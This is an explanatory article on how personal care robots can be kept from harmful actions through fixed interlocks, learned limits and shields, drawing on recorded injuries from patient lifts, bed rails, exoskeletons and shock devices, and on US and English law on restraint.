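# Fixed interlocks and learned limits in personal care robots

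## What is a personal care robot, and what does it mean to forbid it an action?

A personal care robot is a service robot that acts directly to improve a person's quality of life, outside medical use. This definition comes from the international safety standard ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). Service robots do useful work outside industrial automation, and most clean floors, mow lawns or move goods. Personal care robots fetch things for people, feed and dress them, lift them, steady them as they walk or carry them about. These robots can bruise, crush or drop someone, or keep them from going where they want to go.

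Designers can rule out such an action by fitting a separate mechanism that blocks it, training the robot to avoid it, or adding a checker that corrects what the trained robot is about to do.

### Types of robot

ISO names three main types of personal care robot. Mobile servant robots travel to handle objects or exchange information, physical assistant robots supplement or augment what a person's body can do, and person carrier robots take people to a destination. Sorting the robots by how they touch the body helps with questions of injury and freedom.

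Fetching robots touch people least, mostly when they hand something over. One is Lio, a mobile robot with an arm, which passes objects to patients and nurses and takes requests from them. Nieto Agraz, Pfingsthorn and colleagues (2022) classified Lio and 132 other systems in *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care*. They searched in May and June 2020, so their list covers systems built by then, some of which may no longer exist. In guidance on applying its standard, ISO (2019) works through the risks of a fetching robot for older people's homes. That robot is 1.5 metres tall, weighs 150 kilograms, moves at up to 1 metre per second and can lift 2 kilograms with its single arm. Once it has a command, it moves between rooms, finds the object, grasps it and delivers it with no further human input. ISO places it in the high-risk class because it has an arm and is neither small nor light.

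A robot that feeds or dresses someone has to bring its arm up to the person's body and keep it there. The Kinova Jaco, also in the survey by Nieto Agraz and colleagues, is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people who have little or no use of their own arms. The user steers it with a joystick or head movements, and it does tasks that a caregiver used to do, such as picking things up and feeding. Transfer robots bear a person's whole weight. Yurina, from the same survey, lifts and carries patients and can also serve as an electric wheelchair. A caregiver works beside it and controls it by voice or touchscreen.

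The user of a powered walking aid holds on to it and can let go, but the aid can still affect where the user goes. ISO gives an example of semi-autonomous operation in which a physical assistant robot tries to correct the user's chosen path to avoid collisions. An exoskeleton straps to the wearer and supports the wearer's weight or adds to the force of their muscles.

Home humanoids might eventually do several of these jobs. The company 1X has taken pre-orders for one, NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, NEO's first tasks include fetching items, opening doors for guests and turning off the lights at night.

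Several of these machines fall outside the definition at the start of this section. ISO's list of medical robots includes machines that move a patient between bed and wheelchair, and exoskeletons that compensate for a disability of the limbs. The category depends on the intended use, so an exoskeleton that a care worker wears to help transfer a patient counts as a personal care robot, and a robot that serves meals and also dispenses medication belongs to both categories. On this reading, a feeding arm for someone who has lost the use of their hands would probably also be medical, though this depends largely on the use its maker states. The category determines which standards and regulations apply, but it does not change the physical hazard.

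### How many are in use

Robots that give physical help at home are still rare. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses the class "care at home" for robots that help people with age-related limits or disabilities move about and handle things. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists 536 registered sales in that class for 2024, out of about 20.1 million consumer robots of all kinds, or about one in 37,500. The figure leaves out a good deal, because IFR counts machines that need a trained operator as professional robots and counts medical robots separately. A lifting robot in a nursing home would probably not be included.

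The federation's next figures, which cover sales in 2025, appear in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz. It reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids (those above 140 centimetres), but gives no figure for care at home. IFR strongly discourages comparing editions because the sample of suppliers changes from year to year. For example, the reported growth of 37 per cent to 34.2 million implies sales of about 25 million consumer robots in 2024, well above the 20.1 million in the earlier edition.

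The 7,000 humanoids were for commercial and professional work, and many humanoid applications still need a person to operate the robot from a distance. NEO is aimed at private homes, and heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of 2026 as 1X's target for its first private deliveries. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported that robots from the new factory were going first to the company's own testing, including tests in homes. *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, by Abdullahi, describes help for elderly or disabled people as an eventual goal and reports that the company admits it is still refining such uses.

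### Ways to forbid an action

Forbidding a robot an action means building or training it so that the action does not happen, or happens rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable. This differs from telling a nurse never to tie a resident to a bed, because a care home can discipline a nurse who does it, but nobody can hold a robot to account in that way. ISO assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for a robot's autonomous actions, and that neither the robot nor a person who uses it as intended is responsible for harm those actions cause.

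A policy is the rule a robot uses to turn what it senses into its next action. Engineers can write that rule by hand, but in newer robots it is usually a trained neural network that takes inputs such as camera images, joint positions and contact forces and outputs motor commands many times a second. A policy keeps an arm from pressing too hard only if it outputs a gentler command when the contact force rises.

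Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot tries actions, often in simulation, and a program scores the results. Training then adjusts the network to make higher-scoring actions more likely. To discourage hard pressing, engineers can subtract points whenever the force on the person's body exceeds a chosen value.

Such training produces a learned limit, which is a tendency in the policy to avoid certain actions. An arm with a learned limit on force would ease off as it met resistance, because easing off scored well in similar situations during training. Nothing outside the network enforces the limit.

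A fixed interlock is a mechanism or simple program, separate from the robot's task software, that blocks or stops an action when a set condition holds. For example, a circuit connected to a force sensor in the wrist can halt the arm's motors when the force exceeds a set value, whatever the policy commands.

A shield is a checker that runs alongside a learned policy and replaces or corrects any action that would break a stated rule. Before a personal care robot moved its arm, the shield would estimate the force of the proposed movement and, if the force was too high, substitute a slower or shallower one.

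The learned limit affects which movement the policy proposes, and the shield changes the proposal before it reaches the motors. The interlock in this example reacts to a measurement, so some force is already on the body when the interlock acts.

A limit that exists only inside the policy has no effect while a person is steering the robot. An interlock on the motors still works, and so does a shield if its designers route the person's commands through it. This matters for NEO, because The Robot Report says owners can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through chores it cannot yet do. It also matters for wheelchair-mounted arms that users drive with a joystick.

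One example of a forbidden action is entering a "no go" zone, a part of the home that 1X promises NEO will never enter. ISO uses the term "software limits" for restrictions like this, which the control system can place on a robot's operating space, speed or force. A zone is easy to state as a condition, since the robot is either inside it or outside. "Do not hold a person against their will" is much harder to state, because an arm that steadies someone on the way to the bathroom may make the same movement, with the same force, as an arm that keeps them from getting there.

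### Three meanings of "restraint"

The word "restraint" easily causes confusion in discussions of such bans because it has two nearly opposite meanings. People may say that a robot shows restraint when it holds back, for example by pressing less hard than it could. In care, restraint means holding, blocking or confining a person so that they cannot move freely. "The robot needs better restraint" could therefore mean that the robot should hold back more or that it should be better at restraining people.

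ISO uses "restraint" in a third sense. It calls a physical assistant robot "restraint type" if it is "fastened to a human during use", as an exoskeleton is, and "restraint-free type" if it is not. Its examples of the restraint-free type include powered walking aids, because the user can take hold and let go at will. The labels describe how the robot attaches to the body and indicate very little about the user's freedom. A restraint-type exoskeleton may let its wearer walk further than before, while a restraint-free walking aid that locks its wheels or rolls out of reach may leave a frail person stuck in a chair.

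ISO may be dropping the label. The 2024 draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has a clause headed "Wearable robots", and none of its clause headings contains the word "restraint". In June 2026 ISO still listed the new edition as in the approval phase, so the 2014 text remained current. From here on, "restraint" has only its care meaning, and "keeping to a limit" describes a robot that holds back. The legal boundary between help and restraint is a separate question.

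### The dressing case and the night-time case

In the dressing case, a person sits in a wheelchair and cannot move their arms or lean away. A robot arm draws a shirt sleeve over the person's hand, past the elbow and up to the shoulder. The task involves touch, which ISO calls intended contact. ISO advises manufacturers to keep contact forces low enough to avoid pain or discomfort and to plan how the robot starts and ends contact.

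Suppose the cuff catches on the thumb and the robot keeps pulling, so the force on the thumb rises. Most people would pull their hand away. ISO's risk estimate depends partly on whether a person can notice the danger and has time to evade it. This person may well notice the danger but cannot evade it.

The most obvious rule for a robot that dresses people is a limit on how hard it can pull, but the right limit is not clear. The robot has to pull a little to move the sleeve, and a pull that is harmless along the forearm may injure a thumb that the cuff has bent backwards. Even if the robot stops, holding its position keeps the cloth tight and the thumb bent, and the person cannot free themselves.

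In the night-time case, a care home resident with dementia gets out of bed at two in the morning and heads for the door with a walker. The resident may need the toilet or be confused about the time, and may fall. A mobile robot in the room is built roughly like the 150-kilogram fetching robot in ISO's guidance. It could call staff, speak to the resident, block the way, take the walker or hold the resident.

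The resident can keep walking if the robot calls staff or speaks, although a voice in the dark may frighten someone who does not know where it comes from. A limit on force is not much use against blocking, because a robot parked in the doorway exerts no force on anyone. A frail person cannot push a 150-kilogram robot aside, so if there is no other door, the robot has confined them to the room. Yet a stationary robot would ordinarily seem to meet ISO's definition of a safe state, which is one in which the robot does not present an impending hazard.

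Taking away a wheeled walker requires little force. The resident may then be unable to go anywhere, or may walk without it and be more likely to fall. Holding the person is the hardest of the five to judge. A brief grip as the resident loses balance could prevent a broken hip, and a good nurse might do the same. If the robot keeps holding on after the resident is steady and wants to walk on, it is restraining them, even though the force reading may not have changed.

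A sensor can measure most of what goes wrong in the dressing case, even if the right threshold is hard to choose. In the night-time case, the harm depends on what the resident wants, how likely a fall is, and whether somebody is on the way, none of which a force sensor can detect. A ban on excessive force and a ban on confining people may therefore need different mechanisms. A mechanism that suits one ban may fail to enforce the other, or may cause a new injury by stopping the robot at the wrong moment. This raises the question of which mechanism should enforce each ban.

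## What harm has been recorded in elder and disability care?

There are few public reports of injuries by care robots. Patient lifts, bed rails and powered exoskeletons have a longer history, and many of the injuries they caused came from problems such as a frayed strap or a gap beside a mattress, which a simple limit on force or speed would not fix. Such a limit would prevent much of the harm if most injuries came from machines that pushed too hard or moved too fast.

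### Care robots and home humanoids

News reports of people hurt by care robots or home humanoids were still scarce in December 2026. In *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, Ulanoff (2026) described a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest and argued for keeping such robots away from people until they are safe. This did not happen in a care setting, but a similar accident could happen in a home. A position limit that stops the legs when somebody is within reach might have prevented the kick, but a two-legged robot that stops mid-stride may fall on the person.

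The small number of reports is weak evidence of safety, because there are so few robots. IFR counted 536 care-at-home robots sold in 2024. If one in a thousand of them injured somebody each year, together they would cause about one injury every two years, and newspapers might not hear of it. In June 2026, one couple's care robot was still unusual enough for a national news story, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026).

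*Robot-assisted early mobilization for intensive care unit patients* (Warmbein, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of what goes wrong, because someone watched every session. The researchers tested VEMOTION, a robotic medical device that attaches to a hospital bed, at a German university hospital. Nurses secure the patient with belts, and the robot tilts the patient up to 70 degrees and moves the legs in a walking pattern. Sixteen patients had an average of 5.6 sessions each. The researchers recorded two adverse events, both pain, and no serious ones. They also recorded twelve handling errors, meaning mistakes that exposed a patient to a possible hazard, and seven other unexpected events that interrupted or ended a session.

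The errors outnumbered the injuries six to one, and outside a study most of the errors would probably not have been reported beyond the ward. Warmbein and colleagues concluded that the risk was comparable to that of ordinary mobilisation, but they had no comparison group. Their one-sentence summary for social media said that no adverse event had occurred, presumably meaning no serious one.

### Who hears about an injury

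In the United States, where an injury is reported depends on the machine's legal category. Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals and nursing homes have a narrower duty to report, and families at home have none. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A personal care robot sold as a household product would instead fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which invites the public to report incidents online.

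Injuries to workers go to a third regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. One of its cases, which appears in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, concerns an industrial worker who was troubleshooting a laser in February 2019. The worker entered the machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robotic arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. An interlock of this kind normally allows the machine to run only when the door is shut. The designers presumably treated a closed door as a sign that nobody was inside, and a care robot's interlocks could rely on similarly indirect signs.

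Some harm would not be reported to any of these regulators. In the night-time case, a robot that parks in the doorway until morning takes away the resident's freedom for the night but causes no injury to report, and a resident with dementia may not be able to complain. The event might appear in the care home's own notes if anyone saw it.

A recorder on the robot could fill part of this gap. Researchers in Germany have built one for GARMI, a humanoid they designed to help with elder care. In a statement quoted by the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living, the researcher Maximilian Braun said the team logs every interaction between people and the robot to be able to reconstruct any accident. Braun considers such records especially important for older people and people with physical or intellectual disabilities. The team also wants to protect users' privacy and anonymity, which is hard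 to do while keeping a full record of tasks such as washing or dressing.

For a robot with both a learned policy and a shield, a useful record would include the movement the policy proposed, any change the shield made, and the resulting force and position. Without the first two, an investigator could see that an arm pressed too hard but not which component had failed. The same record would also show the doorway case if someone checked it.

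### Patient lifts

Powered patient lifts do the same job as transfer robots. A care worker puts a fabric sling under the person and hooks it to a bar at the end of a boom, which a motor raises and lowers. The FDA treats these lifts as medical devices, so their accidents appear in MAUDE.

The National Employment Law Project, a US workers' rights group, compiled a sample of such reports from 2017 and 2018. The sample, *From FDA MAUDE DATA BASE*, covers ten incidents in eleven entries, two of which are about the same accident. Two people died. The sample is too small and selective to give a rate of injury, but it shows a range of causes. In four incidents, the sling or its attachment broke, came loose or let the person slip out. In three, the lift tipped or began to tip, and in two, the boom or mast dropped. The report of the remaining incident contains almost no detail. No entry describes a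 motor that pressed or pulled too hard.

In one case from April 2018, three therapists were using a lift to move a woman from her bed to a wheelchair. Her back and bottom were already in the chair when she dropped about two inches, the lift tipped forward and the bar hit her head. Staff saw only a bruise. About 20 minutes later her speech became slurred, and the hospital found a fracture in her neck, although the facility's administrator did not know whether she had had it before. The staff could not reproduce the accident the next day. They concluded that they had locked the lift's wheels and that this could have tipped it. Invacare, the manufacturer, warns against locking the wheels in the manual and on the lift itself, because the lift can steady itself under load only if its wheels are free to roll.

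The likely cause was therefore misuse, though it was understandable, since locking the wheels seems careful. Limiting the boom's force or speed probably would not have helped. A switch that blocks the boom while the wheels are locked might have helped, and it needs no learning or judgement, but it would have to act before the person leaves the bed. In another report, a lift got stuck with a resident in the sling and began to tilt while staff kept trying to bring her down. They got her to the floor, but she had a cut arm and a swollen foot.

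Wear caused another accident, in which the boom of a patient lift came down after two nursing assistants had raised a patient an inch or two above her bed. She fell to the floor and needed 72 stitches in her leg. Invacare's technician found stripped gears in the motor unit that moves the boom. The lift dated from April 2001 and had an expected life of eight years. It still had its original motor unit, which had a wear period of two years.

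A software speed limit would not have slowed this fall, because software acts through the motor, and the stripped gears could no longer hold the boom. A separate brake on the boom could have caught it, which is a good argument for fixed mechanisms. The failure here was mechanical, unlike in the better-known case of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose designers relied on software where earlier models had hardware interlocks. But brakes also wear out, and no Invacare technician had serviced this lift before the accident.

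One of the two deaths involved a damaged sling. In February 2018 a nursing assistant working alone was lifting a man from his bed to a chair, although the home's policy required two people. A loop on the sling broke while the man was in the air. He fell, hit his head and later died of the injury. A different loop had broken about a week earlier, and other staff had noticed frayed loops and weak seams, but nobody had replaced the sling.

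No limit on force, speed or position would have triggered in time, because the lift was apparently working normally until the loop broke. Designers could enforce the two-person rule with a fixed interlock, such as two buttons that two workers must hold down together, but a second worker might have trusted the same sling. A learned component in a transfer robot with a camera might learn to spot a frayed loop, and could well do this better than any switch.

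In the other death, the bar that holds the sling came off the boom. Invacare learned of the death only through its monthly check of MAUDE. Without a serial number or further information from the facility, it could not confirm a malfunction or establish the cause. An incident report with no known cause is of little help in choosing a limit for a robot.

### Bed rails and electric beds

People use portable bed rails, which have no motor, to sit up or to avoid rolling out of bed. Whether a rail also counts as a restraint is a legal question. A person can slip into the gap between the rail and the mattress, or get caught in the rail, and suffocate.

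In May 2024 Medline recalled 1.5 million rails after two such deaths, according to CPSC's *Medline Industries Recalls 1.5 Million Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2024). The victims were a 76-year-old woman in an Iowa nursing facility in 2019 and an 87-year-old woman in a South Carolina care facility in 2023, Fortune (2024) reported. Vive Health recalled about 122,000 rails in March 2026. CPSC's *Vive Health Recalls Adult Portable Bed Rails* (2026) lists two deaths, both in September 2024, of a 97-year-old man in assisted living in Texas and a 93-year-old man at home in Florida. Vive Health sold the recalled rails until December 2025. Each notice covers only deaths reported to one company, so these four deaths are far below the national total.

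The cause here is wrong fit. A force limit would not help, because the rail does not push and the person's own weight causes the harm. A position limit could work if the designer built a maximum gap into the product. The United States has a mandatory standard for these rails, and in February 2026 CPSC announced the recall of about 12,355 Vive Health rails that violated it. A position limit works only if the manufacturer keeps to it, and the gap also depends on the mattress and how someone has attached the rail.

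A transfer robot could create the same hazard as a bed rail. If it stops beside a bed with its arm a hand's breadth from the mattress, a person could get trapped in the gap, and a force sensor would detect nothing until they were already caught.

Electric beds are closer to robots because they move the person. The hand controls on Medline's home care beds sparked, melted or caught fire, and people became trapped when they used the beds with other companies' accessories. MedTech Dive reported 12 injuries and one death from the electrical fault, and two injuries and one death from entrapment. Medline first left the beds in use with new instructions, as FDA's *Electronic Homecare Bed Correction* explains. In October 2026 the company stopped selling beds. FDA's *Medline Removes or Corrects All Medline Brand Beds and Accessories* (2026) covers every Medline-brand bed, some for removal and some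 for correction. A speed limit on the bed's motor would have prevented neither problem. A temperature cut-out might have stopped some of the fires, but the entrapments depended on accessories that Medline did not make.

### Powered exoskeletons

Exoskeletons that help paralysed people walk are medical devices, and researchers have watched some of their users closely. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* lists nine risks that the FDA has identified, including falls, skin damage, unintended movement and use error. The list has no separate entry for bones that break without a fall, though several studies have recorded such fractures.

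*Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* reports eleven fractures among participants in a randomised trial, two of them related to the exoskeleton. Those two happened when participants first stood and stepped in the machine, without a fall or other accident. Radiology reports suggested that the heel bones may have been broken before the trial. After the researchers added foot X-rays to the screening, they saw no more device-related fractures and did not have to change how the machine moved.

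*Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports that one participant broke both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session, despite a thorough screening. Bones weaken after paralysis, and the researchers suspected a combination of fragile bone and the load on the heel as it met the ground. That load averaged about 36 per cent of body weight, which is less than each foot carries when a person stands still on both, so a general force limit that permitted standing would also have permitted most of those steps. A limit would have to be based on measurements of the individual's bones.

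The person may also be unable to report the injury. *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation* describes a participant who had no feeling in either leg and suffered a compression fracture of the heel. The first sign was an unusually warm calf. The researchers could not determine when the bone broke or which walking device was responsible. A rule that stops the robot when the user complains of pain would not have protected this participant.

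Poor fit is another cause. If the exoskeleton's knee sits higher or lower than the wearer's, the two joints turn about different points and the straps drag on the leg. He and colleagues reviewed FDA reports and published papers and found two fractures. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* attributes both to misalignment. For *Assessing effects of exoskeleton misalignment on knee joint load during swing* (2022), Bessler-Etten, Schaake and colleagues built an artificial leg that measured forces and torques inside the knee. A real user has no such sensor. The exoskeleton can measure the force at its motors or straps, but a limit on that force may fail to prevent a harmful load inside the knee. A mechanical stop has a similar weakness, because it limits the angle of the machine's knee, which may differ from the angle of the wearer's knee when the fit is poor.

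The frequency of fractures is hard to estimate. Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting*, cite an incidence of 3.4 per cent from earlier research. They found no fractures among their own 33 patients, who had 546 sessions in three French centres. One patient had low blood pressure, fatigue and dizziness, and stopped training. The manufacturer, Wandercraft, sponsored the study, but finding no fractures is unsurprising even if Atalante is no safer than other exoskeletons. If each patient had a 3.4 per cent chance of a fracture, there would be about a 32 per cent chance (0.966 to the power of 33) of seeing none in 33 patients.

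In a clinic, an overhead tether can catch people when they fall. The review *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* includes a study in which three people fell during six days of training. Two of them fell a total of three times, which the review attributes to mechanical programming errors. The third fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. The tether caught them every time. This shows the advantage of a fixed mechanism, because the tether worked whether the fault was in the exoskeleton or the crutches, and nobody had to foresee either fault. However, it needs a rail or frame above the person, which few homes have.

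These figures probably understate the harm, because only 36 of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* gave any information on adverse effects.

### Devices that gave electric shocks

Electric shock devices have hurt disabled people by working as designed, unlike the lifts and exoskeletons that injured people by accident. In the 1980s researchers developed the Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System (SIBIS) for people who repeatedly hit their own heads. A sensor on the head detected a blow and triggered a shock to an arm or leg, which was meant to discourage the next blow.

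The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, serves children and adults with developmental disabilities and behavioural problems. Its staff use a device to shock people through electrodes on the skin when they judge that a person's behaviour calls for it. The center has said that it uses the devices for people who have exhausted other treatment options. But Nonprofit Quarterly quoted a letter to the government in which disability advocates wrote that people had received shocks for getting out of a seat, whispering, slouching and swearing.

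SIBIS could not have given a shock for whispering, because its sensor responded only to blows. In that narrow respect, its fixed condition protected the wearer better than staff discretion did. But SIBIS also gave a shock whenever that condition was met, and its sensor could not detect that the wearer was ill or terrified. The underlying fault in both devices is their purpose, which is to control disabled people with pain. A limit on current might prevent burns, and a limit on the number of shocks might reduce the pain, but neither could correct that purpose.

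FDA had classified such devices in 1979 as aversive conditioning devices. According to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, a court saw a graphic video in 2012 of a patient receiving shocks at the center, and the center was accused in a United Nations report the next year of violating the convention against torture. Most members of an FDA advisory panel then favoured a ban. FDA proposed one in 2016 and issued it in March 2020, having found "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury" that new labels could not correct. RAPS noted that FDA had previously banned only two types of device, prosthetic hair fibres and powdered gloves. The Boston broadcaster WGBH (2020) reported that 45 to 50 people were still exposed to the devices.

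In July 2021 a federal appeals court overturned FDA's ban by two votes to one, as Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021) reported. The judges accepted that FDA could ban a device, but objected that it had banned this one only for treating aggression and self-injury while leaving other uses legal. The court later declined to reconsider, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021).

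People who write prohibitions for robots face a version of the court's problem. FDA objected to a purpose, and a rule about hardware is a clumsy way to prohibit a purpose if the same hardware has acceptable uses. However, the advocacy group ASAN argued that the center's devices are very different from those people use for other purposes. If ASAN is right, a hardware ban could be simple and precise. The equivalent for a robot would be to leave out a part that has no good use in care, such as a shock electrode. Designers cannot leave out an arm that could hold people down, because the robot also needs it to dress them.

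Congress has since strengthened FDA's power to ban devices, and FDA tried again in March 2024. Al-Faruque's *FDA tries again to ban electrical stimulation devices* (2024) reported that the agency was concerned that many of the people affected struggle to speak out about their treatment or make their own decisions. The federal Administration for Community Living listed pain, burns and tissue damage among the risks and estimated that around 50 people had treatment plans that allowed the shocks. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that FDA closed its consultation in May 2024 and was due to issue a final rule in May 2026. JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out* reported that the month passed without a decision. There was still no news of a final rule in early December.

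### Less restraint in Japanese nursing homes

Robots may also reduce coercion in care. Yong Suk Lee of the University of Notre Dame, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston studied surveys of Japanese nursing homes from 2020 and 2022. Homes that used robots reported a decrease in patient restraint, according to The Robot Report's *Robots in nursing homes can improve patient care, employee retention, finds study* (2025). The researchers also linked robot use to fewer staff resignations and a reduction in pressure sores.

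The study defined "robot" broadly, to include transfer robots that lift and turn patients, mobility robots that help them move about and bathe, and monitoring systems such as bed sensors. The monitoring systems seem the most likely to affect restraint. If a sensor alerts staff when a resident is getting up, they can go and help, so they have less reason to keep the resident in bed. In the night-time case, this corresponds to the robot that only calls staff. A bed sensor needs no designed limit to stop it from blocking a door or taking away a walker, because it can't do either.

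However, the association in the surveys does not establish that robots caused the decrease. A home with more money or better managers may be more likely to buy robots and also less likely to restrain people. Homes with robots also employed more staff, which could itself reduce restraint. Finding that restraint fell after homes introduced monitoring systems, but not after they introduced transfer robots, would support the explanation about sensors.

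The homes also reported their own use of restraint, so they may have counted different things. Staff probably recognize tying a resident to a bed as restraint, but they may not see a robot that stands in the doorway, or a walking aid that locks its wheels at night, the same way. A home could then report less restraint even though its residents were no freer to move.

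## When does a robot's action count as restraint in law?

In US nursing homes, inspectors decide whether a device or practice restrains a resident, even if the home has recorded that it does not. For suspected cases, they use the *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (July 2015), a form from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates these homes. A home that never thought of its robot as a restraint could therefore still be breaking the rules.

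As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have ruled on whether a robot's action is restraint. Applying the existing rules to robots requires interpretation, and the answers differ between countries. Some definitions of restraint depend on what happens to the person, and others partly on the carer's purpose.

### The American test

A federal regulation, 42 CFR 483.12, gives nursing home residents the right to be free from physical restraint that the home imposes for discipline or convenience and that their medical symptoms do not require. Inspectors cite violations under code F604. The revised guidance for that code, which took effect in April 2025, defines a physical restraint as any manual method, device, material or equipment that meets all three of these conditions: it is attached or adjacent to the resident's body, the resident cannot easily remove it, and it restricts the resident's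 freedom of movement or normal access to their own body.

A manual method means limiting someone's voluntary movement through body contact, as when a nurse holds a resident's arms. Whether a robot's gripper makes "body contact" in this sense is debatable, but the definition also covers mechanical devices, and a gripper is one. The word "adjacent" extends the definition to things that never touch the resident. For example, staff can restrain a resident by pushing the resident's bed or chair so close to a wall that the resident cannot get up.

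A device counts as easily removable only if the resident can remove it on purpose, in the same way that staff put it on. A buckled lap belt meets this condition if the resident can open the buckle at will, but not if dementia has left them unable to understand buckles, even if their fingers are strong enough. To check this, inspectors have staff ask the resident to show how the device comes off, without giving specific instructions. One example in the guidance is a woman who had never tried to stand up or take off her wheelchair seat belt. Staff thought she could release it, but nobody had tested this, and the guidance treats the case as a violation.

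The same bed rail can therefore restrain one resident and help another. It does not restrain a resident who can lower it, or one who uses a partial rail to pull themselves up and can still get out of bed. It does restrain a resident who is too weak or too confused to lower it, because it keeps them in bed. For the same reason, a manufacturer could not truthfully promise that its robot never restrains anyone, since that depends on the abilities of the person near it.

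"Freedom of movement" also has a narrow meaning, covering only changes of place or position that the person is physically able to control. A belt across the legs of someone who cannot move their legs does not restrict their freedom of movement in this sense, though it might still block access to their body.

Whether an action counts as restraint depends on its effect. Purpose, medical need and alternatives matter when the inspector then decides whether the home may use the restraint. The home must identify a medical symptom that the restraint treats, show that less restrictive measures did not work, use the least restrictive restraint for the least time, and keep reassessing the need for it. A doctor's order without evidence of the symptom is not enough, and neither is a family's request or the staff's good intentions. If a device restrains a resident without treating a medical symptom, the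 guidance classes this as discipline or convenience, even when the effect was accidental.

The guidance also states that falls are generally not a medical symptom that justifies restraint. This matters for robots because the most likely reason for a robot to block someone's way is to prevent a fall.

### The night-time case and the transfer harness

In the night-time case, the robot can call staff, speak to the resident, block the way, take the walker or hold the resident.

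Under the American test, a silent message to a nurse's phone does not restrain a resident, but an audible alarm might. According to the guidance, a bed or chair alarm can restrain residents who become afraid to move in case they set it off. Similarly, a spoken reminder leaves the resident free to keep walking, but a robot that speaks whenever the resident stirs could lead them to lie still.

Blocking a doorway is harder to classify. Once the resident has reached the door, a 150-kilogram robot standing there seems to meet the whole definition of restraint, because it is next to their body, they cannot push it away, and it stops them walking on. The definition may not apply while the resident is still across the room, because the robot is not adjacent to them. But the same regulation prohibits involuntary seclusion, and a robot in the only doorway has much the same effect as an example in the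 guidance, where staff kept a resident in a secured area by refusing to give him the door codes. The home would probably be in breach either way, since a risk of falling does not normally justify restraint.

A designer might try to keep the robot from counting as a restraint by having it move aside on request. Under the easy-removal condition, this works only if the resident can make the request the same way staff do. If staff use an app, or a set phrase that the resident cannot remember, the robot is still a restraint. A robot that moved aside whenever somebody walked towards it would pass the test, but it could not block anyone.

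Taking away the walker may restrict the resident just as much, but it does not fit the American definition well, because the robot leaves nothing attached or adjacent to the resident's body. An inspector might still call it restraint, since CMS describes restraint more broadly on the form, as all devices and practices that restrict freedom of movement.

A grip that only breaks a fall is probably not restraint, because falling is not a voluntary movement. It becomes restraint once the resident is steady, tries to walk on and cannot get loose. The guidance allows restraint in imminent danger, but this exception is meant for violent behaviour, such as attacks on other people. Even then, staff must get a practitioner's order during the restraint or immediately afterwards, and monitor the resident throughout. A robot alone with a resident at night could not meet those conditions unless it also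 called someone.

A transfer harness is attached to the body, and the person in it usually cannot undo it. Whether it restricts their freedom of movement depends on how much they can move by themselves. If they could otherwise stand up or shift about, the harness seems to meet the definition of restraint, so the home would need a medical reason to use it, such as an inability to bear weight. That reason applies only during the transfer. If staff leave the person strapped in afterwards to keep them in one place, they are using the harness for their own convenience.

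Australian rules lead to a similar result. The Government of Western Australia's guide for disability services, *Definitions of regulated restrictive practices* (2021), gives the example of a device that a health professional prescribes to support someone's posture at mealtimes. If staff use it at other times to control the person's behaviour, it becomes mechanical restraint. A robot could follow part of this rule with a timer that alerts staff if the harness stays fastened for longer than a transfer takes. The timer should not open the buckle, because the person might still be in the air.

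### England: capacity, force and deprivation of liberty

In England, much depends on whether the person can make the decision themselves. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows carers to look after people who lack capacity, meaning an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make a particular decision. To have capacity, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Capacity is specific to the decision, so someone may be unable to decide where to live but able to decide to go to the toilet.

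Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer restrains someone by using force, or threatening to, to make them do something they resist, or by restricting their liberty of movement, whether or not they resist. The carer keeps the Act's protection from liability only if they reasonably believe the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. The Act's official notes give everyday examples, such as pulling someone away from a road or putting a seat belt on them in a car.

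This definition does not require a device to be near the body or hard to remove. Blocking the door and taking the walker both restrict the resident's liberty of movement, so both look like restraint. The dressing case can also qualify, because a robot that keeps drawing the sleeve up while the person tries to pull away is using force to do something the person resists.

The conditions are hard to apply to a robot, however. Section 6 concerns acts that somebody intends as restraint, and it depends on what that person reasonably believes. A court would probably not attribute beliefs to a robot, so it would have to consider the beliefs of whoever set the robot to block the door. That person may have chosen the setting weeks earlier and been asleep when the resident got up. A general belief about residents at night seems unlikely to show that it was necessary to block this resident on this occasion.

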